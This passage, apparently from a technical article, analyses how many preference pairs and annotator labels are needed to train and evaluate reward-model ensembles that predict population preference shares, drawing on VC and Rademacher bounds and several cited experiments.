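The first and last steps apply the theorem to **r̂** and **r**\*. The middle step holds because **r̂** has the lowest sample error. C cancels, and sampling k annotators shows that **r**\* has an error of at most 1/(4k), so

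$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{\mathbf r}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4k} + 2\tau$$

In the realistic case, with eight functions and 58 billion pairs, the theorem guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.131, or a typical gap of 36 percentage points. An ensemble of one function and its exact reverse guarantees an error of at most 0.25 without any data. The guarantee for eight functions falls below 0.25 only when the dataset has about 10 billion pairs.

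To guarantee a total error of ε, the developer has to choose k and N together. More functions reduce 1/(4k), but they increase d′ and so τ. If the logarithms are ignored, it is cheapest to allow ε/3 for the first term and 2ε/3 for the second, which means k = 3/(4ε) and τ = ε/3. The number of pairs is of order d′/τ². Since d′ is roughly proportional to dk and k to 1/ε, this gives

$$N \;\sim\; \frac{dk}{\tau^2} \;\sim\; \frac{d}{\varepsilon^3}$$

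up to two logarithmic factors, one from d′ and one from ln(eN/d′).

| Target calibration error | Typical gap (percentage points) | Functions | Pairs for d = 10 | Pairs for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 | 8 | 170 million | 130 billion |
| 0.05 | 22 | 15 | 1.7 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 0.01 | 10 | 75 | 350 billion | 230 trillion |

These figures use the theorem's own d′ and a probability of 95%. The last figure is about 28,000 pairs for every person alive. Because ε is a squared gap, the number of pairs grows with the sixth power of the accuracy, so halving the typical gap takes at least 64 times as many pairs.

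For a fixed dataset, the combined bound has an optimal ensemble size. With a billion pairs and d = 10, the bound is lowest, at 0.059, with 12 functions. It rises to 0.139 with two functions, because so few can't match many different shares, and to 0.085 with fifty, because τ is larger. Halpern and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to prefer small ensembles, which they expect to generalise better. However, the theorem only shows that an upper bound on the error grows with k, and the actual error may not.

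The 1/(4k) term in the combined guarantee also assumes that the class contains every annotator's reward function, a condition that the rate d/ε³ does not show. A linear function of ten numbers is unlikely to capture anyone's preferences over all possible responses. If the class is too simple, even the best ensemble may have an error well above 1/(4k), and more pairs will not reduce it. A longer embedding makes the assumption more plausible but raises d.

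Second, the guarantee applies to the ensemble with the lowest sample error, which is computationally hard to find. If training stops at a sample error η above the minimum, the guarantee becomes 1/(4k) + 2τ + η. The theorem itself covers every ensemble, including any that training returns.

### What the bound is worth for existing datasets

Two errors between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so a bound τ above 1 is uninformative, or "vacuous" in learning theory. In the realistic case, τ drops below 1 at about 39 million pairs. The formula requires N to be at least d′, so it does not apply at 263,256 pairs. With eight functions, the bound for this dataset is below 1 only if d is 45 or less.

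The guarantee is little better in the small case with d = 10 and k = 4. On the largest dataset τ is 0.40, so the guaranteed calibration error is 0.86. The tighter count lowers this to 0.33, which is still worse than the 0.25 achievable without data.

Even these figures are too favourable to the dataset, because its pairs are not independent. The theorem assumes a new prompt for each pair, but the 263,256 pairs come from about 10,400 prompts, or roughly 25 per prompt. Two pairs from the same prompt can share a response and are likely to divide people in similar ways. To apply the theorem as written, a developer would have to keep one pair per prompt and discard 96% of the data.

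Ensembles trained on such datasets may still work. The bound holds even for the least favourable distribution of prompts and preferences, and for the ensemble with the most misleading sample error. Training starts from a pretrained language model and may never come near that ensemble. Halpern and colleagues trained each reward model for a single pass through the data, adjusting all eight billion parameters, for which d is presumably far larger than 4,096. Small ensembles still beat the best possible single reward function on held-out prompts. The theorem does not explain that success. The evidence for it is the held-out test, where the 738-pair calculation applies because the ensemble is fixed before anyone looks at the test pairs.

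The theorem does show that the task is learnable. For any finite d and k, the gap between sample error and calibration error (after allowing for C) shrinks to zero as the number of pairs grows, whatever the population's preferences. If the VC dimension is infinite, the gap may not shrink to zero, because an ensemble may be able to memorise a dataset of any size.

In the formula, doubling the number of functions slightly more than doubles the number of pairs, and halving τ slightly more than quadruples it. But the formula gives an upper bound, so the number of pairs that learning requires could grow more slowly.

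### Choosing one answer for everyone

A bound for a simpler problem helps show where the third power of 1/ε comes from. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies collective decisions with too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. Its examples include juries, legislatures and the training of language models on human preferences.

In the simplest version, each issue has two possible answers. Each data point is a randomly drawn issue and one random person's answer to it. The decision-maker uses these data to choose a profile, which is a list of answers to all issues, from a limited set of candidates. The aim is to agree with as many people as possible, on average over issues. For preference data, an issue is a compared pair, each sampled answer is a single label, and a profile corresponds to one reward function.

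Qiu proves that the agreement measured on the sample is within ε of the population's for every candidate profile at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled answers is at least

$$\frac{c\,d}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln d + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here d is the VC dimension of the set of candidates and c is an unspecified constant, so the formula gives a rate but no sample sizes. The profile with the most agreement in the sample is within 2ε of the best candidate, by the same argument that produced the 2τ above.

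The proof reduces disagreement among people to an ordinary classification problem. It replaces each issue with two copies, one labelled "yes" and one labelled "no", and draws each copy in proportion to the number of people who give that answer. Each copy then has a single right answer, so the classical VC bound applies. A profile gives the same answer on both copies, so the duplication does not increase the VC dimension. Halpern and colleagues need the pseudo-dimension for an ensemble because it predicts a share rather than a "yes" or "no", and this reduction is not enough for that case.

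Qiu also gives a bound for issues with m possible outcomes each, where answers to different issues can be combined in any way. The number of samples is then of order m ln m times the number of issues, divided by ε². For a chat assistant, this number would be impractically large, because every prompt is a separate issue. Learning about prompts that no annotator has seen is possible only if the set of candidates is restricted.

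The ε in the two-answer bound measures lost agreement, while the ε in pairwise calibration is a squared gap, but for a single reward function the two scales match. If a function ranks one response of a pair higher, and a fraction q of people disagree with it, then its squared error on that pair is

$$q^2 = q - q(1-q)$$

The product q(1 − q) is the same whichever response the function prefers, because switching the preferred response only swaps q and 1 − q. Losing one percentage point of agreement therefore adds exactly 0.01 to the calibration error. Apart from logarithmic factors, Qiu's bound has the same rate as the generalisation theorem with k = 1, where the number of pairs is of order d/ε².

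But the two guarantees use different benchmarks. Qiu compares the chosen profile with the best single profile, which still has a calibration error of 0.137 if every pair splits 63–37. Reducing the calibration error itself to ε can take many reward functions, and sampling annotators is guaranteed to achieve this only with on the order of 1/ε reward functions. Each function increases d′, which adds the extra factor of 1/ε in d/ε³.

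## Whether the number of pairs must grow with the ensemble

Because the theorem's bound grows with the ensemble size k, Halpern and colleagues expect small ensembles to generalise better. But that growth may come from the method of proof, since a different method gives a single bound that covers ensembles of every size and does not depend on k.

### Fitting coin flips

Take N compared pairs and ignore what the annotators said. For each pair, flip a coin to decide which response counts as the right one, then find the reward function that agrees with the coins most often. The accuracy of this best function, averaged over all possible coin flips, minus 50%, is the Rademacher complexity of the class on those pairs. In symbols,

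$$R = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \max_r \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, b_i(r)$$

where σᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the coin, and bᵢ(r) is 1 if r prefers the first response of pair i and 0 otherwise. R is 0 for a class with only one function, and 1/2 for a class that can produce every combination of answers.

In the earlier example with thoroughness and politeness, linear functions can produce six of the eight possible combinations of preferences on the three pairs. They therefore fit six of the eight coin patterns perfectly and get two of the three pairs right on the other two patterns. The average accuracy is 91.7%, so R is 0.417.

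An ensemble's accuracy on the coin flips is the average share it predicts for the responses the coins chose. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, this is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed the accuracy of the best member. Mixing functions therefore does not help to fit coin flips, and R is the same however many functions the ensemble has.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved this for weighted averages of any class of functions. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 5*, concludes that learning a mixture is statistically no harder than learning a single function.

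### A bound without k

Applying this to calibration takes three steps. The application is not in Halpern and colleagues' paper, but each step is a textbook result.

The first step again compares the dataset with a hypothetical second one from the same source. Swapping the i-th entries of the two datasets changes no probabilities, so a coin flip can decide each swap. On average, the largest gap between sample error and population error is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the squared errors.

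Next, the squared errors have at most twice the complexity of the predicted shares. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so changing the predicted share changes the squared error by at most twice as much. Because the observed share differs from pair to pair, the bound requires a version of the lemma that allows a different function on each pair, which Krishnamurthy proves.

Finally, the predicted shares of all ensembles have the same complexity as single reward functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ensemble of every size therefore satisfies

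$$\left|\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\mathbf{r}) - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{r}) - C\right| \;\le\; 4R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where R is now also averaged over datasets. The first term is below 0.05 if the best reward function's average accuracy on coin flips is below 51.25%.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives a limit on R from Sauer's lemma:

$$R \le \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(eN/d)}{N}}$$

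For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, this brings 4R down to 0.05 at about 680 million pairs. Recording the answers as −1/2 and 1/2 instead of 0 and 1 leaves R unchanged but halves the limit, so 151 million pairs are enough. The theorem requires 58 billion for eight functions and 5.9 billion even for one. According to the textbook, a more careful argument called chaining removes the logarithm, so the number of pairs is of order d/τ².

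The theorem's bound grows with k because the pseudo-dimension counts every crossing of a threshold, however slight. An ensemble with more functions can produce more patterns of crossings, but many of these patterns differ only by tiny changes in the predicted shares, which barely affect the squared error or R.

Because τ no longer grows with k, each additional function now lowers the guaranteed bound on the total error, 1/(4k) + 2τ. With a billion pairs and d = 10, the bound is 0.023 with 12 functions, the earlier optimum, and 0.008 with 50. If the ensemble is large enough to make 1/(4k) negligible, a total error of ε requires τ = ε/2, and the number of pairs needed is of order d/ε² instead of d/ε³.

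| Target calibration error | d = 10, bound with k | d = 10, bound without k | d = 4,096, bound with k | d = 4,096, bound without k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 170 million | 0.41 million | 130 billion | 150 million |
| 0.05 | 1.7 billion | 1.8 million | 1.3 trillion | 690 million |
| 0.01 | 350 billion | 57 million | 230 trillion | 22 billion |

For the largest dataset in the experiments, with d = 10 and four functions, the guaranteed calibration error falls from 0.86 to 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 achievable without data. But independence requires using only one pair per prompt, and the guaranteed error then rises to 0.58. With d = 4,096, the guarantee is useless whether we use one pair per prompt or all of them.

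A developer can also estimate R directly instead of bounding it through d. Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single set of coin flips gives a good estimate when N is large. Because mixing reward functions doesn't increase R, it is enough to train one reward function on the coin flips, even if the developer plans to use fifty. However, training may miss the best-fitting function and so underestimate R. A model with eight billion trainable parameters could probably memorise the coin flips, in which case R would be close to 1/2 and the bound would be uninformative.

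### How few pairs could be enough

For a single reward function, the rate d/τ² is the best possible without further assumptions. The proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* uses d equally likely pairs on which the functions can produce every combination of answers. The population leans slightly to one side on each pair, and the method must infer which side from the labels. With fewer than d/(512ε²) labels, one per sampled pair, any method has, for some pattern of leanings, at least a one-in-eight chance of choosing a function that is ε worse than the best one. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, this threshold is 3,200 labels. The book's section heading gives 8d/ε², but the proof yields d/(512ε²).

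This lower bound does not apply to ensembles. For ε = 0.05, the proof uses pairs on which preferences split 70–30. The best single function has a calibration error of 0.09 on these pairs, but an ensemble can have an error of 0.04 by predicting 50% everywhere, without knowing which option the majority prefers.

A weaker lower bound, of order d/ε, applies to ensembles. Suppose everyone agrees on every pair, and the functions can produce every combination of answers on d pairs. One of these pairs is very common, and the others together make up a fraction 8ε of the distribution. If both answers to each pair are equally likely, any prediction for a pair missing from the sample has an expected squared error of at least 1/4. The sample must therefore include about half of the rare pairs, which takes roughly d/(16ε) draws. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, that is about 25,600 pairs, regardless of how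 many annotators judge each one. The table above gives 22 billion for the same case, so the gap between the two bounds is very wide.

Faster rates for squared error narrow this range only slightly if the ensemble may be of any size. They exploit the fact that an ensemble close to the truth has nearly the same squared error as the truth on every sample, so chance favours it less. Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Some Local Measures of Complexity of Convex Hulls and Generalization Bounds*, derive bounds for weighted averages from this kind of local complexity. A standard calculation for a class of VC dimension d gives

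$$N \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2 - 1/(d+1)}$$

with constants that depend on d. The exponent is 1.91 for d = 10 and 1.9998 for d = 4,096, so for a realistic embedding the improvement on 1/ε² is negligible.

### What still favours small ensembles

Faster rates help much more if a few reward functions describe the population. Krishnamurthy notes that in linear regression the error falls like 1/N when the linear model is true, compared with 1/√N in general. Suppose the population consists of k types of people and the class contains a reward function for each. Standard results on least squares then give the best-fitting ensemble of k functions a calibration error of order dk/N, up to logarithms. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of dk/ε pairs, which is fewer than d/ε² when k is well below 1/ε.

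In this case the factor k appears again, so a smaller ensemble has a better guarantee. But whether a small ensemble is enough depends on the population. If preferences are too varied for a few functions to represent, the sampling bound gives k of order 1/ε, and dk/ε is again d/ε².

Small ensembles have practical advantages whether or not the number of pairs must grow with the ensemble. In Halpern and colleagues' method, each additional function requires another fine-tuning run, and eight models of eight billion parameters each require storing 64 billion parameters. A service that shows users a range of views has to run every model on every request. Accuracy gains on held-out prompts also tended to taper off at around six functions. Halpern and colleagues further argue that a few shared viewpoints carry less risk of echo chambers than a separate model for every user.

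### When the scores matter

The bounds so far concern only which response each function prefers. If a developer wants the scores themselves, the number of pairs also depends on which responses the annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues study this dependence for a single score function, assuming that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the class contains the true scores.

Their analysis compares a pair's margin, the difference between its two true scores, with a learned function's error in estimating that margin. The function ranks the pair correctly if the error is smaller than the margin, so a pair with a wider margin can be ranked correctly despite a larger error.

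Connectivity, λ, measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. Any two candidate score functions may differ in their margins on the training pairs and in their margins on the test pairs. Up to a constant, λ is the smallest ratio of the first difference to the second, over all choices of two functions. Suppose annotators compare formal answers only with formal ones and casual answers only with casual ones. Adding five points to every casual answer's score then changes no training margin, but it can reverse the ranking of a formal answer and a casual one. If the class of score functions allows such a shift, λ is zero, and more pairs of the same kind will not help.

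The mean squared error of the estimated margins is at most of order c_N/λ, where c_N depends on the Rademacher complexity of the score differences and typically falls like 1/√N. By Markov's inequality, few pairs can have an error much larger than this. For every threshold t above zero,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(|\text{margin}| \ge t) - \frac{D\,c_N}{t^2\lambda}$$

where D is a constant. To keep the last term the same, half the connectivity requires four times as many pairs, and half the margin requires sixteen times as many. Since this is an upper bound on the error, the real cost may be lower.

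In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true ranking but spread the scores out evenly, which widened the smallest margins. Accuracy rose most when there were few training pairs. In another simulation, they varied how the rejected responses were chosen. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

They also trained linear reward functions on embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, using a separate reward model to supply the right answers.

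| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but does better than both safety-focused datasets, which have much lower connectivity to the test pairs. This evidence is weak, because there are only four datasets, the best one comes from the same source as the test, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The experiment does show how pessimistic worst-case bounds can be, since 10,000 pairs were enough for a linear function of 4,096 numbers to reach 82% accuracy.

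Developers can influence both quantities when they build a dataset. One common method generates several responses to a prompt, picks the best and pairs it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a version in which the rejected response is drawn independently. They prove that generating more candidates widens the margins but reduces connectivity. With many candidates, nearly every comparison involves a top response, so the data contain little information about how mediocre responses compare with each other.

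On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs built from 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built from two. The paper counts log₂ 16, or four, comparisons to find the best of 16 candidates, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament has 15 comparisons, so the smaller dataset needs 30,720 and the larger one 8,192. The method saves human effort only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 much faster than by making 15 comparisons.

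Selected pairs also fall outside the generalisation theorem, which assumes that both responses are random draws from the base model.

### Predicting answers and estimating weights

If everyone has the same linear reward function, learning its coefficients can be far harder than predicting people's answers, as Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) showed in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*.

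Without noise, predicting all but a fraction ε of the answers takes on the order of (ℓ + ln(1/δ))/ε random pairs, where ℓ is the length of the embedding. The coefficients may still be impossible to learn. Suppose the coefficients are known to be non-negative, and one response in every pair is both more thorough and more polite than the other. Everyone prefers that response, whether they care mostly about thoroughness or mostly about politeness, so the developer can predict every answer without learning anything about the coefficients.

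Noise makes it harder to predict the better response but can make the coefficients easier to estimate. If a pair splits 50.1–49.9, it takes about 680,000 labels to identify the majority side with 95% confidence. A data source made up of such near-ties can require arbitrarily many labels, so Ge and colleagues get an efficient method only by assuming that near-ties are rare and the embeddings are well spread out. Calibration avoids this difficulty, because a prediction of 50% for the 50.1–49.9 pair is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

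Bradley–Terry noise helps estimate the coefficients because the split in answers reveals the size of the score gap, whereas noise-free answers give only its sign. Under this model, a pair that splits 73–27 has a score gap of about one, and each such gap gives an equation for the coefficients. The estimation error then falls like √(ℓ/N) if the differences between embeddings vary enough in every direction, which for linear functions is the same condition as good connectivity. This calculation depends entirely on the noise model. If the 27% have different values rather than having misjudged, the split does not measure a gap on any shared scale.

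Choosing the pairs helps even without noise. Suppose the weights a person gives to thoroughness and politeness are non-negative and sum to one, and the developer can write responses with any mix of the two qualities. A pair that trades equal amounts of them shows which weight is larger. Each later pair can halve the remaining range, so ten answers locate the weights to within a thousandth. Ge and colleagues prove that well-chosen pairs also make efficient estimation possible in higher dimensions, with or without noise.

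## How many annotators should judge each pair

A developer who can afford 40,000 labels could have one person judge each of 40,000 pairs, or ten people judge each of 4,000. In the generalisation theorem, the number of labels per pair, n, affects only the constant C that separates sample error from calibration error. Single labels on many pairs are usually better for training, but measuring the trained ensemble's calibration takes at least two labels per pair, and preferably ten or more.

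### Where the constant C comes from

Take one pair and one fixed ensemble. The observed miss, p̂ − p, is the sum of the ensemble's real miss, p̂ − p^⋆, and the luck of the draw in choosing n annotators, p^⋆ − p. Halpern and colleagues square this sum and average over all possible draws:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat p - p)^2 = (\hat p - p^\star)^2 + 2(\hat p - p^\star)\,\mathbb{E}(p^\star - p) + \mathbb{E}(p^\star - p)^2$$

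The middle term is zero because the observed share is right on average. The last term is the variance of a share based on n random votes, which is p^⋆(1 − p^⋆)/n. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat{\mathcal L}(\mathbf r) = \mathcal L(\mathbf r) + C, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^\star(1-p^\star)\big]$$

If every pair splits 63–37, p^⋆(1 − p^⋆) is 0.233, and the expected sample errors are as follows.

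| Labels per pair (n) | Perfectly calibrated ensemble (equals C) | Best single reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.160 |

C is the same for every ensemble, so the two columns differ by 0.137 in every row, and even single labels rank the candidates correctly on average.

But without knowing C, we can't tell how good the best ensemble is. Suppose an ensemble has a sample error of 0.07 on a large dataset with four labels per pair. C could be anything from 0, if people are unanimous on every pair, to 0.0625, if they always split evenly. The calibration error is then between 0.0075 and 0.07, which means a typical gap of 9 to 26 percentage points.

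The held-out errors that Halpern and colleagues report include C, because they compare predictions with observed shares. Their benchmark for a single reward function uses the test votes themselves, predicting the majority choice on every pair. With four labels per pair and a 63–37 split everywhere, the benchmark's average error would be 0.113, while a real single function could do no better than 0.195. Beating the benchmark is therefore harder for an ensemble than beating a real single function.

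### Estimating C from repeated labels

With two or more labels per pair, a developer can estimate C and subtract it. The observed p(1 − p) is too small on average, because a small panel tends to look more united than the population it comes from:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,p^\star(1-p^\star)$$

The expected value of p(1 − p)/(n − 1) is p^⋆(1 − p^⋆)/n, the pair's contribution to C, so its average over the dataset is an unbiased estimate of C. With four labels, a 3–1 vote contributes 0.0625 to the estimate, a 2–2 vote 0.083 and a unanimous vote nothing. If the population splits 63–37, these contributions average 0.058 across random panels, which matches p^⋆(1 − p^⋆)/n.

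For n = 2, the corrected error on a pair is the product of the ensemble's misses on the two votes. If the ensemble predicts 0.65 and one person votes for each response, the misses are −0.35 and 0.65, and their product is −0.23. The average over many pairs is right, even though a negative squared error makes no sense for a single pair. The random errors in the two votes are independent, so they cancel on average when we multiply the misses, whereas squaring a single miss also squares its random error, which does not cancel.

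This is also why n = 1 allows no correction. One population might split evenly on every pair, while another is unanimous on every pair but favours the first response on half of them, with no pattern that the reward functions can detect. Single labels look like coin flips in both cases. An ensemble that always predicts 50% has a sample error of 0.25 in both, but its calibration error is zero in the first population and 0.25 in the second. A second label per pair would distinguish the two populations, since two people disagree half the time in the first and never in the second.

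If each pair has only one label, the developer has to make a further assumption. They could assume that similar pairs have similar preference shares, so that labels on neighbouring pairs can stand in for repeated ones. They could instead assume that some ensemble in the class is perfectly calibrated, in which case the lowest expected sample error equals C, but that assumes part of what the check is supposed to establish.

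The correction requires independent yes-or-no votes, and MultiPref's labels don't seem to be that. If four annotators flipped coins on every pair, the larger side would get 69% of the votes on average, and any real agreement would raise that figure, but MultiPref's average is 63%. Perhaps a tie counts as half a vote for each response, or perhaps experts and crowdworkers tend to prefer opposite responses. Half-votes are easy to handle because the sample variance of the labels divided by n still estimates the noise correctly, but opposing groups are harder because the four labels are then not independent draws from one population.

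### Training on a fixed budget

Suppose the budget is a million labels and d = 10. The bound from the previous section that does not depend on k gives these values of τ, the largest difference between sample error and calibration error after allowing for C, at 95% probability:

| Labels per pair | Compared pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.095 |

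This comparison is unfair to repeated labels, because a worst-case bound gives them no credit for reducing noise. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse a model in which they do help. All annotators apply the same linear score to an example and differ only through random noise, and the developer fits a logistic regression to every raw label. The variance of the fitted coefficients' direction then has the form

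$$\frac{1}{N}\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

where b comes from noise in the labels and a from any mismatch between the logistic curve and the way annotators really choose. With a budget of B = N × n labels, this equals (an + b)/B. If the logistic curve is right, a is zero and only the total number of labels matters. If it is wrong, the variance grows with n, so new pairs are worth more than repeated labels. Repeated labels never come out ahead.

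Collecting several labels per pair can help if new pairs are expensive. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, the variance for a given budget is lowest with n = √(bc/a) labels per pair. When a = b and a pair costs as much as four labels, n is two. But a language model can write two responses for very little, and each new annotator has to read them even if the pair is reused, so reusing pairs saves little.

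Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) report contrary evidence in *Quantity vs Quality*. They trained classifiers to compare poker hands and to recognise handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. As the noise increased, collecting more labels for old examples became more important relative to adding new ones, because too many wrong labels damaged the classifiers. Each digit has one correct label, though, so averaging away disagreement only removes errors, whereas in preference data the ensemble has to learn the disagreement.

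### Checking on a fixed budget

For choosing between two finished ensembles, A and B, single labels are again the most efficient. The difference between their squared errors on a pair is

$$(\hat p_A - p)^2 - (\hat p_B - p)^2 = (\hat p_A - \hat p_B)(\hat p_A + \hat p_B - 2p)$$

The observed share p is no longer squared, so a single vote per pair gives the right answer on average. Spreading the votes over more pairs also averages out differences between pairs. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for binary classifiers in *Don't Label Twice*. The best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to collect one label for each of as many examples as possible.

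Measuring the calibration error itself is a different problem. Suppose every pair splits 63–37 and the ensemble's gaps are normally distributed with a typical size of ten percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.01. Suppose also that the developer wants the corrected estimate to have a standard error of 0.002.

| Labels per pair | Pairs needed | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,800 | 29,600 |
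| 4 | 2,900 | 11,600 |
| 10 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 25 | 190 | 4,700 |
| 50 | 110 | 5,400 |

When the number of labels per pair, n, is small, most of the noise comes from multiplying the random variation in one annotator's label by that in another's. This part of the variance falls roughly as 1/n². For a fixed total number of labels, doubling n cuts it by a factor of four or more but only halves the number of pairs. Beyond about 25 labels per pair, adding more stops helping because too few pairs remain to represent the whole distribution.

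A developer with a million labels could therefore use about 995,000 for training, with one label per pair, and the rest for testing, with 25 labels on each of about 200 pairs. Each test pair needs a newly drawn set of annotators, because if the same 25 people judge every pair, their peculiarities do not average out.

### What a majority vote does to the shares

Many datasets store only the majority's answer. Suppose 75% of people prefer the first response in a pair. The majority of three random annotators prefers it if all three do (42.2%) or exactly two do (also 42.2%), so the stored label favours it 84.4% of the time. An ensemble that learns these labels perfectly will predict 84%, although the true share is 75%.

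| Preference share | One raw vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 63% | 63% | 69% | 73% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

A developer who pays for nine annotators per pair but stores only the majority vote gets a more distorted picture of the population than one who pays for a single vote. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the majority labels are biased. If every label is the majority of exactly three independent votes, the developer can in principle use the table in reverse to recover the population's 75% from the observed 84%. This correction fails when panel sizes vary and nobody recorded them.

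Cheng and colleagues derive the same distortion for logistic regression. Fitting all the raw labels recovers the true coefficients, but fitting majority votes inflates them by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of labels per item. For a 63–37 split, taking the majority of nine votes raises the score gap from 0.53 to 1.34. In experiments on two real datasets and a semi-synthetic one, models trained on majority votes were poorly calibrated and made more classification errors.

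In their theory, when the logistic curve is wrong, increasing the number of annotators per pair, n, keeps improving the estimated direction of the coefficients if the developer uses majority votes, but stops improving it with raw labels. This helps someone who only wants to know which response most people prefer. Even then, on a fixed budget, the loss from having fewer pairs outweighs the gain, because the variance falls only like 1/√n while the number of pairs falls like 1/n.

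### Experiments with many items or many raters

Several recent experiments favour far more raters per item than this analysis suggests. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the comparison of two models on rating tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. Model A answered exactly as the human population does, and model B did the same but with some added noise. They fitted the simulated populations to five real datasets, varied the total budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and recorded which combinations allowed a significance test to detect that A was better.

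For each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one performance measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found similar numbers. With mean absolute error as the measure, the smallest sufficient budget used 50 or 100 ratings per item on six of seven datasets and one per item on the seventh.

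Much of the conflict comes from how performance is measured. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the simulations as showing that more items generally help when the aim is to match the majority, and more raters help when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. Their measures of that range use absolute differences, which can favour the wrong prediction when there are few labels. For a pair that splits 63–37, the mean absolute error against single votes is 0.47 for the correct prediction of 63% and 0.37 for an overconfident prediction of 100%, so the overconfident prediction scores better. Even with four votes, a prediction of 75% scores better than one of 63%. The correct prediction has the lowest mean squared error for any number of votes.

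The simulations also drew as many answers from each model as from the human raters, so adding raters made both the human and the model shares more precise. An ensemble's predicted share is already exact, so adding raters would help it less. For these reasons, the experiments do not show that preference data for squared-error training need more than ten labels per pair.

Earlier simulations ignored what happens when the same people rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examined this by resampling real ratings, including a dataset in which all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the best number of raters for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 when the resampling kept each rater's answers together instead of drawing new raters for every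 item.

In a second dataset, each group of raters judged a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the budget needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. One rating per comment was still best for accuracy, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest, although the best number in the safety dataset was 40.

### Training automatic raters to predict shares

The most direct test of many pairs against many labels comes from language models that judge other models' responses, known as autoraters. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two such models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state the share of people who would prefer one response to another. They compared two datasets of 50,000 labels each. One had 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, and the models learned to reproduce the observed shares. The other had 50,000 pairs with a single label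 each, and the models learned by reinforcement learning with a reward of

$$1 - (\hat p - y)^2$$

where y is the single vote, recorded as 0 or 1. This is one minus the sample error for n = 1. By the decomposition above, its expected value is highest when the prediction equals the true share, even though no pair has a second vote.

On 1,000 test pairs with ten labels each, the mean squared errors were as follows.

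| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with rescaled confidence | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| 5,000 pairs with ten labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 50,000 pairs with one label | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The first row shows the best method that left the models' weights unchanged. The two trained versions differ in both training method and data, so Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. It did worse than when trained on the 50,000 pairs with one label each, which supports their view that variety in the prompts mattered more than precise labels. The larger set may also have meant more training steps, so this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of variety.

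The test errors include C, which is at most 0.025 for ten labels, so the best model's true error is between 0.051 and 0.076, a typical gap of 23 to 28 percentage points. C is the same for every model on the same test pairs, so it doesn't affect the differences between rows.

The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas such as a safety advocate or an everyday user. Nobody has shown that human disagreement is equally easy to learn from single votes.

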